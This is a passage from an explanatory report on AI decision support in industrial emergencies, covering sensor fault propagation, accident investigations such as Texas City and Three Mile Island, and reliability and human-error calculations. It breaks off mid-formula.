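# AI Decision Support in Industrial Emergencies: Reliability, Fault Propagation and Human Oversight

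## What AI decision support does in a plant emergency

In a chemical plant, refinery or power station, a decision support system is software that diagnoses the plant's condition or recommends actions, while a person decides and acts. Its main users are control-room operators, who need it most during an upset, such as when a pump fails or a valve sticks and pressure starts to climb. The crew then has to find the cause and choose a response before automatic equipment shuts the plant down. Newer systems use artificial intelligence for part of this work.

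### The control room during an upset

Sensors across the plant measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels. In normal running, automatic control loops use these readings to make small corrections. For example, if the level in a tank drops below its setpoint (the value the operators want), a loop opens a valve slightly. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a hypothetical plant that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. Even this simplified design has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of duty and standby pumps and 11 automatic safety functions.

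An alarm sounds when a reading strays too far for the control loops to correct. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Alarms often fail to meet this standard in real plant upsets. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours.

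Crews follow written procedures to decide what to do next. The US rule for hazardous chemical processes, eCFR's *Operating procedures*, requires owners to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and to make qualified operators responsible for it. Nuclear power stations have emergency operating procedures, which operators must follow after a serious event such as a reactor shutdown. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), operators check that the automatic equipment has worked, use a fixed logic to select the right procedure, and carry it out until the plant reaches a lasting safe state.

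Such procedures come in two designs. An event-based procedure starts from a named accident, such as a broken steam line, so the crew must identify the accident before it can respond well. According to the IAEA's safety guide, analysts can foresee only a finite number of events, and these procedures offer no set method for handling two at once. A symptom-based procedure starts from measured values and a ranked list of critical safety functions, and the crew can follow it without knowing what broke. The IAEA prefers this design. This matters for AI because many of the tools described below offer a diagnosis, and symptom-based procedures are designed to work without one.

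The safety instrumented system backs up the operators. It is automatic equipment, separate from normal control, that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit, an action engineers call a trip. HSE's *Control systems* calls for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system, because a shared sensor, power supply or maintenance team can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two safeguards that engineers had counted as separate.

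Where safety depends on an operator acting on an alarm, HSE typically assumes that the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred at best. If a plant claims that an alarm and its operator together cut a risk by more than a factor of ten, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes them as a safety instrumented system, which carries heavier duties.

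Field operators work outside the control room, reading local gauges and turning valves by hand. When a reading on a screen looks doubtful, sending one of them to look may be the only independent check. Guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2013) distinguishes plants whose own trained staff respond to a chemical release from plants that rely on local public responders. Those responders also have software, though it is not necessarily AI. The EPA describes one such program, ALOHA, which estimates how far a toxic cloud will drift downwind. For road and rail accidents, responders carry the *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024) from PHMSA, the US pipeline and hazardous materials regulator. These aids deal with where the danger is going, while control-room tools deal with what is wrong inside the plant and what to do about it.

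### From sensor to plant response

Six stages lie between a physical change in the plant and its final outcome. The example in the table is a distillation column whose condenser is losing cooling water. Vapour no longer condenses fast enough, so pressure builds at the top of the column.

| Stage | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | An instrument turns a physical quantity into a reading | The pressure reading climbs |
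| Signal validation | Software or a person checks whether to believe the reading, usually against others | A second pressure gauge agrees |
| Diagnosis | Software or a person infers the cause | The condenser has lost cooling |
| Recommendation | Software proposes an action | Cut the feed to the column |
| Operator decision | A person accepts, changes or rejects the proposal | The operator lowers the feed setpoint |
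| Plant response | The process reacts and produces new readings | Pressure levels off below the trip limit |

An error at one stage can pass to the next, which engineers call fault propagation. If the pressure gauge's reading had drifted upwards while the real pressure stayed the same, and there was no second gauge to check it against, even a flawless diagnostic model could have identified the condenser as the cause, and the operator would have cut production unnecessarily. A gauge stuck at a normal value is worse, because it hides a real rise in pressure from every later stage that relies on it.

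Vyas and Mercangöz point out that software may identify a fault correctly and still recommend an action that brings on a trip sooner. They also found that in four of their 20 scenarios, all losses of condenser cooling, no single action they evaluated would have saved the run.

### Three kinds of tool

Probabilistic models start from what engineers already know about the plant. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used one for a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their influence diagram is a graph that links possible faults, measurements and actions, and it rests on expert knowledge and on the physical equations of the equipment. It takes in observations and works out how probable each fault is. It then scores each action a by its expected utility:

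EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here P(h | e) is the probability of fault h given the evidence e, U(a, h) measures how good the result would be if the operator took action a and h were the true fault, and the sum runs over all the faults in the diagram. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that a pump has failed and a 30% chance that only its sensor has. Starting the standby pump is worth 100 in the first case and 60 in the second, while waiting is worth 0 and 100. Starting the pump scores 88 and waiting scores 30, so the tool advises starting it and gives specific values and a procedure. An engineer can inspect every number in such a model, but the model can never diagnose a fault that nobody put into the diagram.

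Neural networks instead learn from examples, which come mostly from simulators because real accidents are scarce. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) presents one such network for the OPR1000, a Korean reactor design. It takes in plant variables such as temperatures and pressures, along with the on-or-off states of seven safety components and of the operators' emergency interventions, and forecasts how the plant variables will develop. Other networks output a category, such as the type of fault. Some also output an uncertainty estimate, as does one Bayesian network in the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025). The OPR1000 network learned from one simulation code's results for one family of accidents, the loss of a cooling-water system, at one plant design, so its training gives no reason to trust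 it on a different accident.

Language models take text as input, so they can handle material that the other tools cannot, such as a typed question, a list of alarms or a procedure page retrieved by a search tool. They respond in words with an answer or a proposed action. The assistant in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) has the usual arrangement. Ordinary code first computes quantities such as total power and average heater temperature from live sensor data. When an operator asks whether it is safe to raise the power, the system sends the question and those figures to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which replies in plain language. Other designs give the model more structure. In *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025), language-model agents work with event trees, which are diagrams of how an accident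 branches depending on which safeguards hold.

Andreas Bye, who studies human factors at the Halden project in Norway, draws a practical distinction between the last two kinds in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026). Bye argues that engineers can test a trained network much as they test other software, because it can to a certain extent be relied on to give the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may invent things. The distinction is useful, but a network with consistent outputs can still make the same mistake every time.

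### Advice and automatic control

All these tools can give advice, and most could also control the plant directly. The difference is whether the operator decides what to do. *Bots and Brains*, a set of consultancy slides by Craig, places advice on the second of four levels that run from manual control to high automation. At that level, the system makes suggestions and the operator still makes the final decision.

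Much recent research leaves out the human operator. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) let language models supervise the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a test problem since the 1990s. The models could change nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops, run one of four audited procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing. They could not move a valve directly, and a program screened each proposal before it took effect. The agents of Vyas and Mercangöz also act on their simulated plant without an operator. Such experiments provide some evidence about diagnosis and recommendation, but none about whether a tired operator would notice that a recommendation was wrong.

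In practice, the distinction between decision support and automation can be unclear. Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" An operator who has two minutes and no means of checking a recommendation may do little more than approve it.

### Why emergencies are hard to validate for

Validation means testing whether a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it, but emergency conditions are hard to obtain for testing.

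The first obstacle is the number of emergencies needed to show that a tool is reliable. If a tool handles n independent emergencies without an error, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To support a rate of one in a hundred, the best that HSE allows for an operator, the tool would need to handle about 300 emergencies in a row without an error. Bye says nuclear process control demands failure rates of around one in a million, which would take about three million emergencies. No plant has a record that long, and a new reactor design has no record at all.

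Developers use simulators to produce accidents by the thousand, but these may not closely resemble real ones. The plant in *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* is a simplified model built with a video-game library. Even far more detailed simulations can be set up in ways that favour the software. Alhazmi's forward simulations started from the exact state of the plant and included the disturbance under way, and the 13 core scenarios contained no sensor faults. Alhazmi chose this set-up to isolate errors of reasoning and calls it an upper bound. As a result, sensor failure and signal validation, the two stages where trouble often starts, went largely untested. Vyas and Mercangöz similarly checked proposed actions on a simulator that matched the simulated plant exactly, which no model can do for a real plant.

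Tests can also easily leave out speed. In Alhazmi's tests, every accepted action took effect after a fixed three minutes of plant time, however long the model took to answer. A real emergency continues while the model works out its answer, and it changes the plant that the software has to interpret. The IAEA warns that when a problem occurs during a reactor shutdown, much of the automatic protection may be inhibited and instruments limited while many alarms are active, and operators may have to act quickly. A model that learned normal conditions at full power has little basis for interpreting a plant in this state.

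Real accidents don't leave good test data either. Fire, power loss and corrosive vapour can disable instruments, so the log may stop at the most important moment. Even a complete log contains only instrument readings, which may not match the plant's true state. Someone has to reconstruct the cause before anyone can judge whether a diagnosis was right.

### Accuracy, teamwork and safety

People who call an AI system reliable may mean that the model is accurate, that operators do better with it than without it, or that the plant is safer. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

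Accuracy is the easiest property to measure, and most published results concern it. For example, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests language models on the examination that US reactor operators must take for their licence. A high mark shows knowledge of the material the examination covers, but it doesn't show what the model would recommend from a faulty reading or what an operator would do with the answer.

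Researchers have to test AI decision support with people to find out whether it improves their performance. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compares one group that had prioritised alarms and digital procedures with another that also had AI advice. In one scenario, the group with AI advice was more accurate and faced fewer alarms. The same model can also produce the opposite result. Bye notes that users may distrust a system that is always right and trust one that gives wrong answers, so good operators may ignore accurate advice or abandon a correct judgement because of inaccurate advice.

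Plant safety is the hardest of the three to show, and researchers often measure something else instead. Without any intervention, 18 of Vyas and Mercangöz's 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With checks on the proposed actions, three of the four small language models they tested cut that to between five and eight. The fourth, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no check, seven when fixed rules screened its proposals, and 15 when a language model screened them, so the language model check was worse than no check. These results measure what happened to the plant, which a test of diagnosis can't do. But a plant stop often means the safety instrumented system worked as intended, and the study's economic score counts it as lost money. Fewer stops do have some safety value, because an emergency shutdown itself strains equipment. Whether a plant that keeps running through a fault is safer than one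 that trips depends on how close it came to the limit, and on whether the trip would still have worked if the software had been wrong.

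## Accident investigations: what false readings did to operators

Official accident investigations give the most detailed accounts of people running a plant on false readings, because investigators can test the failed instrument, interview the crew and calculate what the plant was doing. At Three Mile Island, Texas City, Buncefield and Fukushima Daiichi, the false reading was of a valve's position or a liquid level. None of these control rooms had an AI adviser, so any claim about how one would have performed is inference.

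### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to release it, as designed, but stuck open when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but it showed only that a signal to close had been sent, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

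Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The operators had learned to watch the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. The leaking valve was on top of this tank, and when a leak occurs there, the level in the tank can rise while the reactor loses water. The operators feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the flow from the pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was then uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

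Other readings in the control room suggested that the light was wrong. The panel displayed the cooling water's pressure and temperature, which together meant that the water was turning to steam, but no instrument showed this directly. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind.

A decision support system that relied on the light for the valve's position would have started from the same mistake as the crew. But a simple program that compared the temperature with the boiling point of water at the measured pressure would probably have flagged the steam early. It is harder to guess how a trained neural network would have done. Before the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on large pipe breaks. A developer who took training cases from the safety analyses of that time might have included few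 small leaks, and perhaps none through this valve.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while almost nothing came out. The 170-foot tower overflowed, liquid sprayed from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

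The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so it could never show more than about nine feet. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the transmitter's readings alongside the levels investigators later calculated.

| Time | Level on the screen | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
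| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The reading fell as the tower filled because the transmitter measured how much the liquid buoyed up a solid body hung in it. Once the body was fully submerged, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, and heating the tower lowered that density. The Board's tests showed that the submerged instrument would read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. At the temperature in the base of the tower, the actual liquid's density was about 0.55 times that of water. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 78%, the reading at 1:04 p.m. The data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid.

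The control room operator believed the reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound because its parts had worn and jammed, and he took its silence as confirmation. Nobody could check the level by eye because the sight glass on the tower had been too dirty to read for years. When the pressure jumped at 12:41 p.m., the crew blamed overheating, which had caused similar jumps in earlier startups.

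Two comparisons would have exposed the error. One was between the transmitter and a separate alarm, which should have sounded when the transmitter read 78%. The night shift had filled the tower until the transmitter read 99% without the alarm sounding, so at least one of the two instruments was faulty. No procedure or training material gave the alarm's set point, and nobody noticed the discrepancy. By early afternoon the false reading had fallen to 78%, and the two instruments no longer disagreed.

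The other comparison was between the flow into the tower and the flow out of it. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering, and a faulty flow reading showed about 4,100 leaving. Even on those figures, the tower was gaining some 460 gallons a minute. It held about 910 gallons per foot of height, so the level should have been rising by roughly 30 feet an hour, but the transmitter showed it falling. The two flows appeared on separate screens, and the startup procedure did not include a step for comparing them.

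An AI model fed by these instruments would have received a plausible level reading, a silent alarm and some apparent outflow. Training on the tower's earlier startups might have made the model worse at recognizing the problem. Crews regularly filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range and then saw the reading drop, so the model would probably have learned that this was normal. A language model asked about the falling level could easily have given the same explanation as the operator. Software that calculated the flow balance would have caught the problem, even with the bad flow reading. Software with access to maintenance records might also have caught it, because staff had reported the transmitter as inaccurate before the restart and supervisors had postponed the repair.

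### Buncefield, 2005

On 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, England. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, the tank's gauge stuck at 03:05 and the level on the screen stopped changing. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none of them could sound.

An independent switch should have shut off the flow when the petrol level got too high. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the contractor's staff left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof of the tank. The vapour exploded just after 06:01. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

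The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, and no alarm came. Their one screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. They also had no access to the flow rate in the pipeline, which rose without their knowledge from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

Comparing the incoming flow with the unchanging level would have revealed the stuck gauge. The regulators say that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm on such a mismatch. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the depot already had a related function. Operators could enter a tank's intended movement, and the system could alert them if the level did not match it. The function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

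Even good software could not have told from the gauge reading alone whether the gauge had stuck or the tank was neither filling nor emptying, because both produce a flat line. It would also have needed the pipeline flow, or at least a record that the tank was receiving petrol. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and a model with that history might have flagged the flat line as a possible fault. But staff recorded only some of these failures, which would have weakened any training data drawn from the site's logs.

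### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, 2011

The reactor at Fukushima lost cooling after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, and heat from the damaged reactor then made its water-level gauge give false readings.

The water-level gauge compares the water pressure in two pipes, as the Fukushima Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* explains. One pipe, the reference leg, should always stay full. The other connects to the reactor vessel, and its pressure changes with the water level inside. The smaller the difference between the two pressures, the higher the displayed level. If water evaporates from the reference leg, the difference shrinks and the displayed level rises, although no water has entered the reactor. The gauge at unit 1 converted a pressure range of about 77 kilopascals into eight metres of water level, so each metre of water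 lost from the reference leg added about a metre to the reading.

At 00:30 on 12 March, the reading rose to 1.3 metres above the top of the fuel and stayed there until about 06:00. TEPCO, the plant's owner, later worked out that this roughly matched a partly empty reference leg and a real water level below the gauge's lower connection, which is slightly below the bottom of the fuel. Anyone who trusted the display would have thought the fuel was covered, when the water had probably dropped beneath it. By noon the reading had fallen to 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel. This was closer to the true level, but only because the second pipe had probably dried out as well.

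A second gauge read about 0.8 metres lower, possibly because its longer reference leg held more water. This gap was a sign that something was wrong. But if the gap was the same when the first gauge read 1.3 metres, both gauges showed water above the fuel. Signal validation would have detected the difference in level but found no disagreement on the more important question of whether the fuel was covered.

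A model without knowledge of this failure would probably have treated the rise as a sign of recovery. Data on how much water had actually entered the reactor and how hot the gauge's pipes were could have corrected this error. The Committee also warns investigators against discarding measurements without good reason, because they would lose some of the few clues they had. Software that rejects every unusual reading carries the same risk.

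### The missing comparison

In all four accidents, the false indication was believable and evidence against it existed elsewhere, but no step required anyone to compare the two. At Three Mile Island the evidence was on the control panel, and at Texas City it was on another screen. At Buncefield the pipeline's controllers had it, but the depot's supervisors did not. At Fukushima the two gauges disagreed, but seeing that both could be wrong required understanding how they worked.

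Most of the useful checks relied on simple physics, and ordinary code could have run them continuously. This is an argument for software in the control room. The Texas City operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and fatigue would not have affected a program. But the case is stronger for checks based on physical laws than for a model that learns from past readings, because those readings may contain the same error.

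AI advice could also have made matters worse. The Texas City operator already had two indications that seemed to agree, a falling level reading and an alarm that had not sounded. A recommendation based on the same level transmitter would have looked like a third, although it added no new evidence. AI advice can provide an independent check only if it draws on information that the existing indications do not use.

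### Hindsight and missing near misses

The operators had to find the crucial clue among many others, without knowing, as we do, how the accident would end. At Texas City, one person was running three process units as well as the startup. BP argued afterwards that following the written procedure would have prevented the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board replied that managers had tolerated departures from the procedure for years, and that most of the tower's 19 startups in the previous five years had deviated from it. The Kemeny Commission concluded that operators' actions at Three Mile Island turned a minor incident into a serious one, but that poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room had contributed to those actions.

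Hindsight also makes the imagined software look better than it may have been, because a check chosen after an accident will catch that accident. We cannot tell from the reports how often the same check would have raised a false alarm on an ordinary day. During a startup, for instance, flows in and out often differ simply because equipment is filling. Operators would soon have started ignoring an alarm that went off every time.

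Even the "true" values in these reports are partly reconstructions. The Texas City levels were calculated. The Fukushima Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* states that radiation made it difficult to inspect the reactors directly. Much of the useful data from Three Mile Island survived because the reactor's supplier had installed a temporary recorder for the plant's startup and never removed it.

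The biggest limitation of this evidence is that it comes from accidents, and near misses rarely get the same attention. In September 1977, a relief valve also stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. An engineer at the reactor's supplier warned that the same event at full power could uncover the core, but no new instructions reached other plants before Three Mile Island. At Texas City, the vent system had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and the company investigated only three of them.

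A public report is even less likely when an operator distrusts a false reading and prevents an accident. Four investigations can therefore show that a false reading can lead to disaster, but not how often it does. The Kemeny Commission had to look beyond the accident at Three Mile Island to judge how likely it had been, so it used a 1974 study's estimates of the chances of different reactor failures. By those estimates, a similar accident should have been expected within the more than 400 reactor-years that US nuclear plants had accumulated by 1979.

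## Calculating how a sensor fault becomes a wrong action

Before a tool is used in an emergency, engineers can estimate how often a false sensor reading will lead to a wrong action. They break the path from sensor to action into steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities. The estimate depends heavily on whether the people and equipment along the path can fail for the same reason.

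### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a sensor feeding the diagnostic model is faulty in 5% of emergencies. Signal validation misses one in five of these faults. When it does, the model gives a wrong diagnosis 60% of the time. In all other emergencies, the model is wrong 3% of the time.

A fault gets past validation in 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 of emergencies and leads to a wrong diagnosis in 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. Wrong diagnoses in the other 0.99 of emergencies add 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297, for a total of 0.0357. If every wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong recommendation, the tool gives wrong advice in about one in 28 emergencies.

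If operators catch 70% of all wrong advice, whatever its cause, wrong actions still occur in 1.07% of emergencies. But operators may be much worse at catching wrong advice caused by a faulty sensor, because their own screen shows the same false reading. If they catch only 20% of that advice and 70% of other wrong advice, this rises to 1.37%.

| Per emergency | From sensor faults | From other causes | Total | Share from sensor faults |
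|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 0.0060 | 0.0297 | 0.0357 | 17% |
| Wrong actions if operators catch 70% of everything | 0.0018 | 0.0089 | 0.0107 | 17% |
| Wrong actions if they catch 20% of fault-caused errors | 0.0048 | 0.0089 | 0.0137 | 35% |

The total rises by 28%, but wrong actions caused by sensor faults rise to more than two and a half times their earlier level.

### Common-cause failure between model and operator

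An engineer who treats the model and the operator as separate safeguards multiplies their failure probabilities. This is correct only if the operator is equally likely to miss a model error regardless of its cause. A faulty sensor that misleads both is a common-cause failure, and it makes the operator much less likely to catch the model's error. If the share of errors the operator catches falls from 70% to 20%, for example, the human check reduces the number of errors by a factor of only 1.25 instead of 3.3.

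Even if the model in the example never made a mistake on good readings, sensor faults would still cause wrong actions in 0.0048 of emergencies. Halving the number of faults that validation misses would cut that to 0.0024. Giving operators a second gauge instead would cut it to 0.0018, if that brought their catch rate for these errors back to 70%.

Operators and an AI model can share a weakness through past data as well as through a common sensor. At Texas City, a model trained on earlier startups would probably have produced the same assessment as the operators, because its training data and their experience came from the same misleading readings.

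In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), three safety specialists at the Norwegian oil company Equinor, similarly argue that current proposals for managing AI risk rely too much on the operator as the last barrier and assume that effective oversight is possible. They would assess AI with the methods that oil companies already use for safety barriers, which should be as independent of one another as practicable. They say the industry still needs practical tools for doing so.

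### From a wrong diagnosis to a wrong procedure

Where a plant uses event-based procedures, the diagnosis determines which procedure the crew opens, so a wrong diagnosis is more damaging than an ordinary slip. *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system* (Lee, Kim and Seong, 2008) takes its error rates from a 1983 handbook, which gives a 0.003 chance of skipping an item when operators tick off the steps of a long procedure. Over 12 steps, the chance of skipping at least one is 1 − 0.997¹² = 3.5%. Wrong advice is about equally likely in the worked example, at 3.57%, but it sends the crew through 12 steps written for a different accident. A colleague who checked the crew's work against that procedure would miss the error, because every step would have been done correctly.

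Some designers automate the link between diagnosis and procedure. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, use a neural network to identify the event from 33 variables in a simulated gas-cooled reactor. Their software then finds the matching emergency procedure and links its steps to the controls on the operator's screens. They write that automatic diagnosis eliminates the human errors of manual diagnosis. But if the network misidentifies the event, the operator receives complete, well-presented instructions for the wrong event. Symptom-based procedures offer some protection, because the crew keeps checking the critical safety functions whatever the diagnosis.

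Acting on wrong advice also changes the readings that come next. For example, an operator might control a small heat-producing chemical reactor by setting the flow of cooling water by hand, aiming for 80°C. An automatic trip with its own sensor stops the reaction at 95°C. The main temperature sensor has drifted and reads 12 degrees low, so the screen shows 68°C when the reactor is at 80°C. An AI adviser that uses this sensor diagnoses too much cooling and recommends less water. The operator cuts the flow until the screen shows 80°C. The reactor is now at 92°C, three degrees below the trip, but the advice appears to have worked.

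### Finding these paths before use

Engineers have several methods for finding such paths on paper. In one, failure modes and effects analysis, analysts list each component, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do. One entry for the reactor would be "main temperature sensor reads low", and a careful analyst would trace its effects to the screen, the adviser and the cooling water. The method usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss combinations. It also works better for a pump than for a neural network, because nobody can list all the ways a neural network can be wrong.

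In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method dating from the 1960s, a team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each flow, pressure and temperature. For "more temperature" in the reactor, the team would ask what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist. They might well list the operator's display and the AI adviser as two safeguards without noticing that both depend on the same sensor.

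Analysts build a fault tree by working backwards from an accident to its possible causes. They join the causes with AND gates, where every cause must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. Suppose the accident is that the reactor overheats and nothing stops it. This requires a wrong action by the operator AND a failure of the trip. The wrong action can come from a sensor fault OR from another error in the advice, so its probability is the 0.0137 calculated in the worked example. If the trip fails one time in a hundred, the accident follows in 0.0137 × 0.01 = 0.000137 of emergencies, or about one in 7,300.

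Now suppose the owner saves money by connecting the trip to the main temperature sensor. When the reactor is at 95°C, that sensor shows 83°C, so the trip does nothing. If all the sensor-caused errors come from this sensor reading low, the trip fails in all of them, and the accident follows in 0.0048 + (0.0089 × 0.01) = 0.0049 of emergencies, or about one in 200. The risk is about 36 times higher, although no component has become less reliable.

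A recent design for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen shares sensors in a similar way. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes an adviser that forecasts how leaking gas will spread, so that operators can act before the gas reaches its flammability limit and triggers an automatic shutdown. The shutdown has its own conventional logic, so a bad forecast cannot block it. But the adviser uses copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings. If a shared calibration error made the sensors read low, the forecast would be too low and the shutdown would come too late. The proposed input checks look for problems such as missing values and flat lines, so they would not catch a slow drift. A second component should flag unusual inputs, but the researchers have not yet developed the checks or this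 component in detail.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. It can find accidents in which every part works as designed. The nuclear industry has evaluated and applied it since roughly 2011, according to a study sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw who or what controls the process and what feedback each controller receives. Next, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains, they ask whether each control action could cause harm if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, too long or too short. For the operator's control of the reactor's cooling water, they might write:

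| How the action goes wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Absent | The operator does not add cooling when the reactor is too hot |
| Incorrect | The operator cuts cooling when the reactor is at or above 80°C |
| Mistimed | The operator adds cooling only after the reaction has begun to outrun it |
| Too short | The operator adds cooling but stops when the false reading returns to 80°C |

The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes the causes that analysts commonly look for with human operators, which are poor feedback, a mistaken understanding of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures. All three could apply to the reactor. The sensor reads low, the operator believes that the adviser has independent evidence, and the procedure has no step for comparing the main sensor with the trip's sensor.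 The team might then require the adviser to recommend less cooling only when both sensors agree. They would repeat the analysis with that rule in place and find that a fault in the second sensor could now block good advice.

STPA also changes how designers treat an operator who accepts bad advice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies the method to algorithms in public administration. It classifies the failure of a person who could overturn a wrong recommendation to do so as an unsafe control action, of the type "action not provided when needed". Designers list this failure in the same table as other unsafe actions and must find and address its causes.

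A fault tree produces a probability, but only for causes that the analysts thought of. STPA takes a lot of expert labour and produces no probabilities. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, combines hazard analysis with estimates of common-cause failure for digital control systems in nuclear plants.

### Estimating operator error

Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that estimates how often people will fail at a task. A current example is the method in NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022. Analysts describe the action that the crew must take and split it into critical tasks. For each task, they decide whether the crew could fail at detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision or coordinating with other teams. Tables supply a starting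 probability for each kind of failure, which the analysts multiply by weights for conditions such as poor lighting or an ambiguous procedure. This gives Pc, the chance of a mistake. They separately estimate Pt, the chance that the crew will need more time than it has, and combine the two:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

If Pc is 0.3 and Pt is 0.1, the crew fails 37% of the time.

In the tables, false information is one of the worst conditions a crew can face. The lowest probability for a failure of understanding is 0.001, but the starting value is 0.3 when key information is misleading. If the data may mislead and the procedure gives no guidance to look for confirming evidence, as at Texas City, the analyst applies a weight of 30.

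An analyst could treat wrong AI advice as misleading information and use the same 0.3, which assumes that the crew catches about 70% of wrong advice, as in the first version of the worked example. That would be a guess, because the 0.3 does not come from crews working with AI. The NRC drew its data from nuclear simulators and operations, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Its staff finished the IDHEAS-ECA manuscript in July 2022, before language-model assistants came into wide use.

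Some of the weights are placeholders for effects that nobody has measured. The NRC uses 1.1 where research suggests that a condition does harm but gives no numbers. The absence of a colleague to cross-check a decision has this weight, so the low figure is not evidence that cross-checking hardly matters. The problem extends beyond this method, and Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, writes that analysts lack validated models and data.

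Bye argues that existing methods can still cover AI. Most modern ones start from the person's role, which Bye considers more important than how engineers built the technology. The argument is persuasive about the structure of the analysis, since detection, understanding and decision are still the right places to look for failure. But an analyst needs two error rates for a crew with an adviser, one for when the advice is right and one for when it is wrong, because a single average would hide the cases that matter most.

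### Published calculations for advice systems

The worked example leaves out how often the same crew would have gone wrong without the tool. Lee and colleagues made that comparison in 2008 for a simulated pressurised-water reactor. A tube in a steam generator has ruptured, and the sensors for the pressure in the reactor's cooling system have all failed from a common cause. The automatic trip therefore does not act, and the operator has to recognise the accident and shut the reactor down by hand. For an operator with a diagnosis tool, the probability of a correct assessment is:

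P(correct) = b × [f + (1 − f) × q] + (1 − b) × f × r

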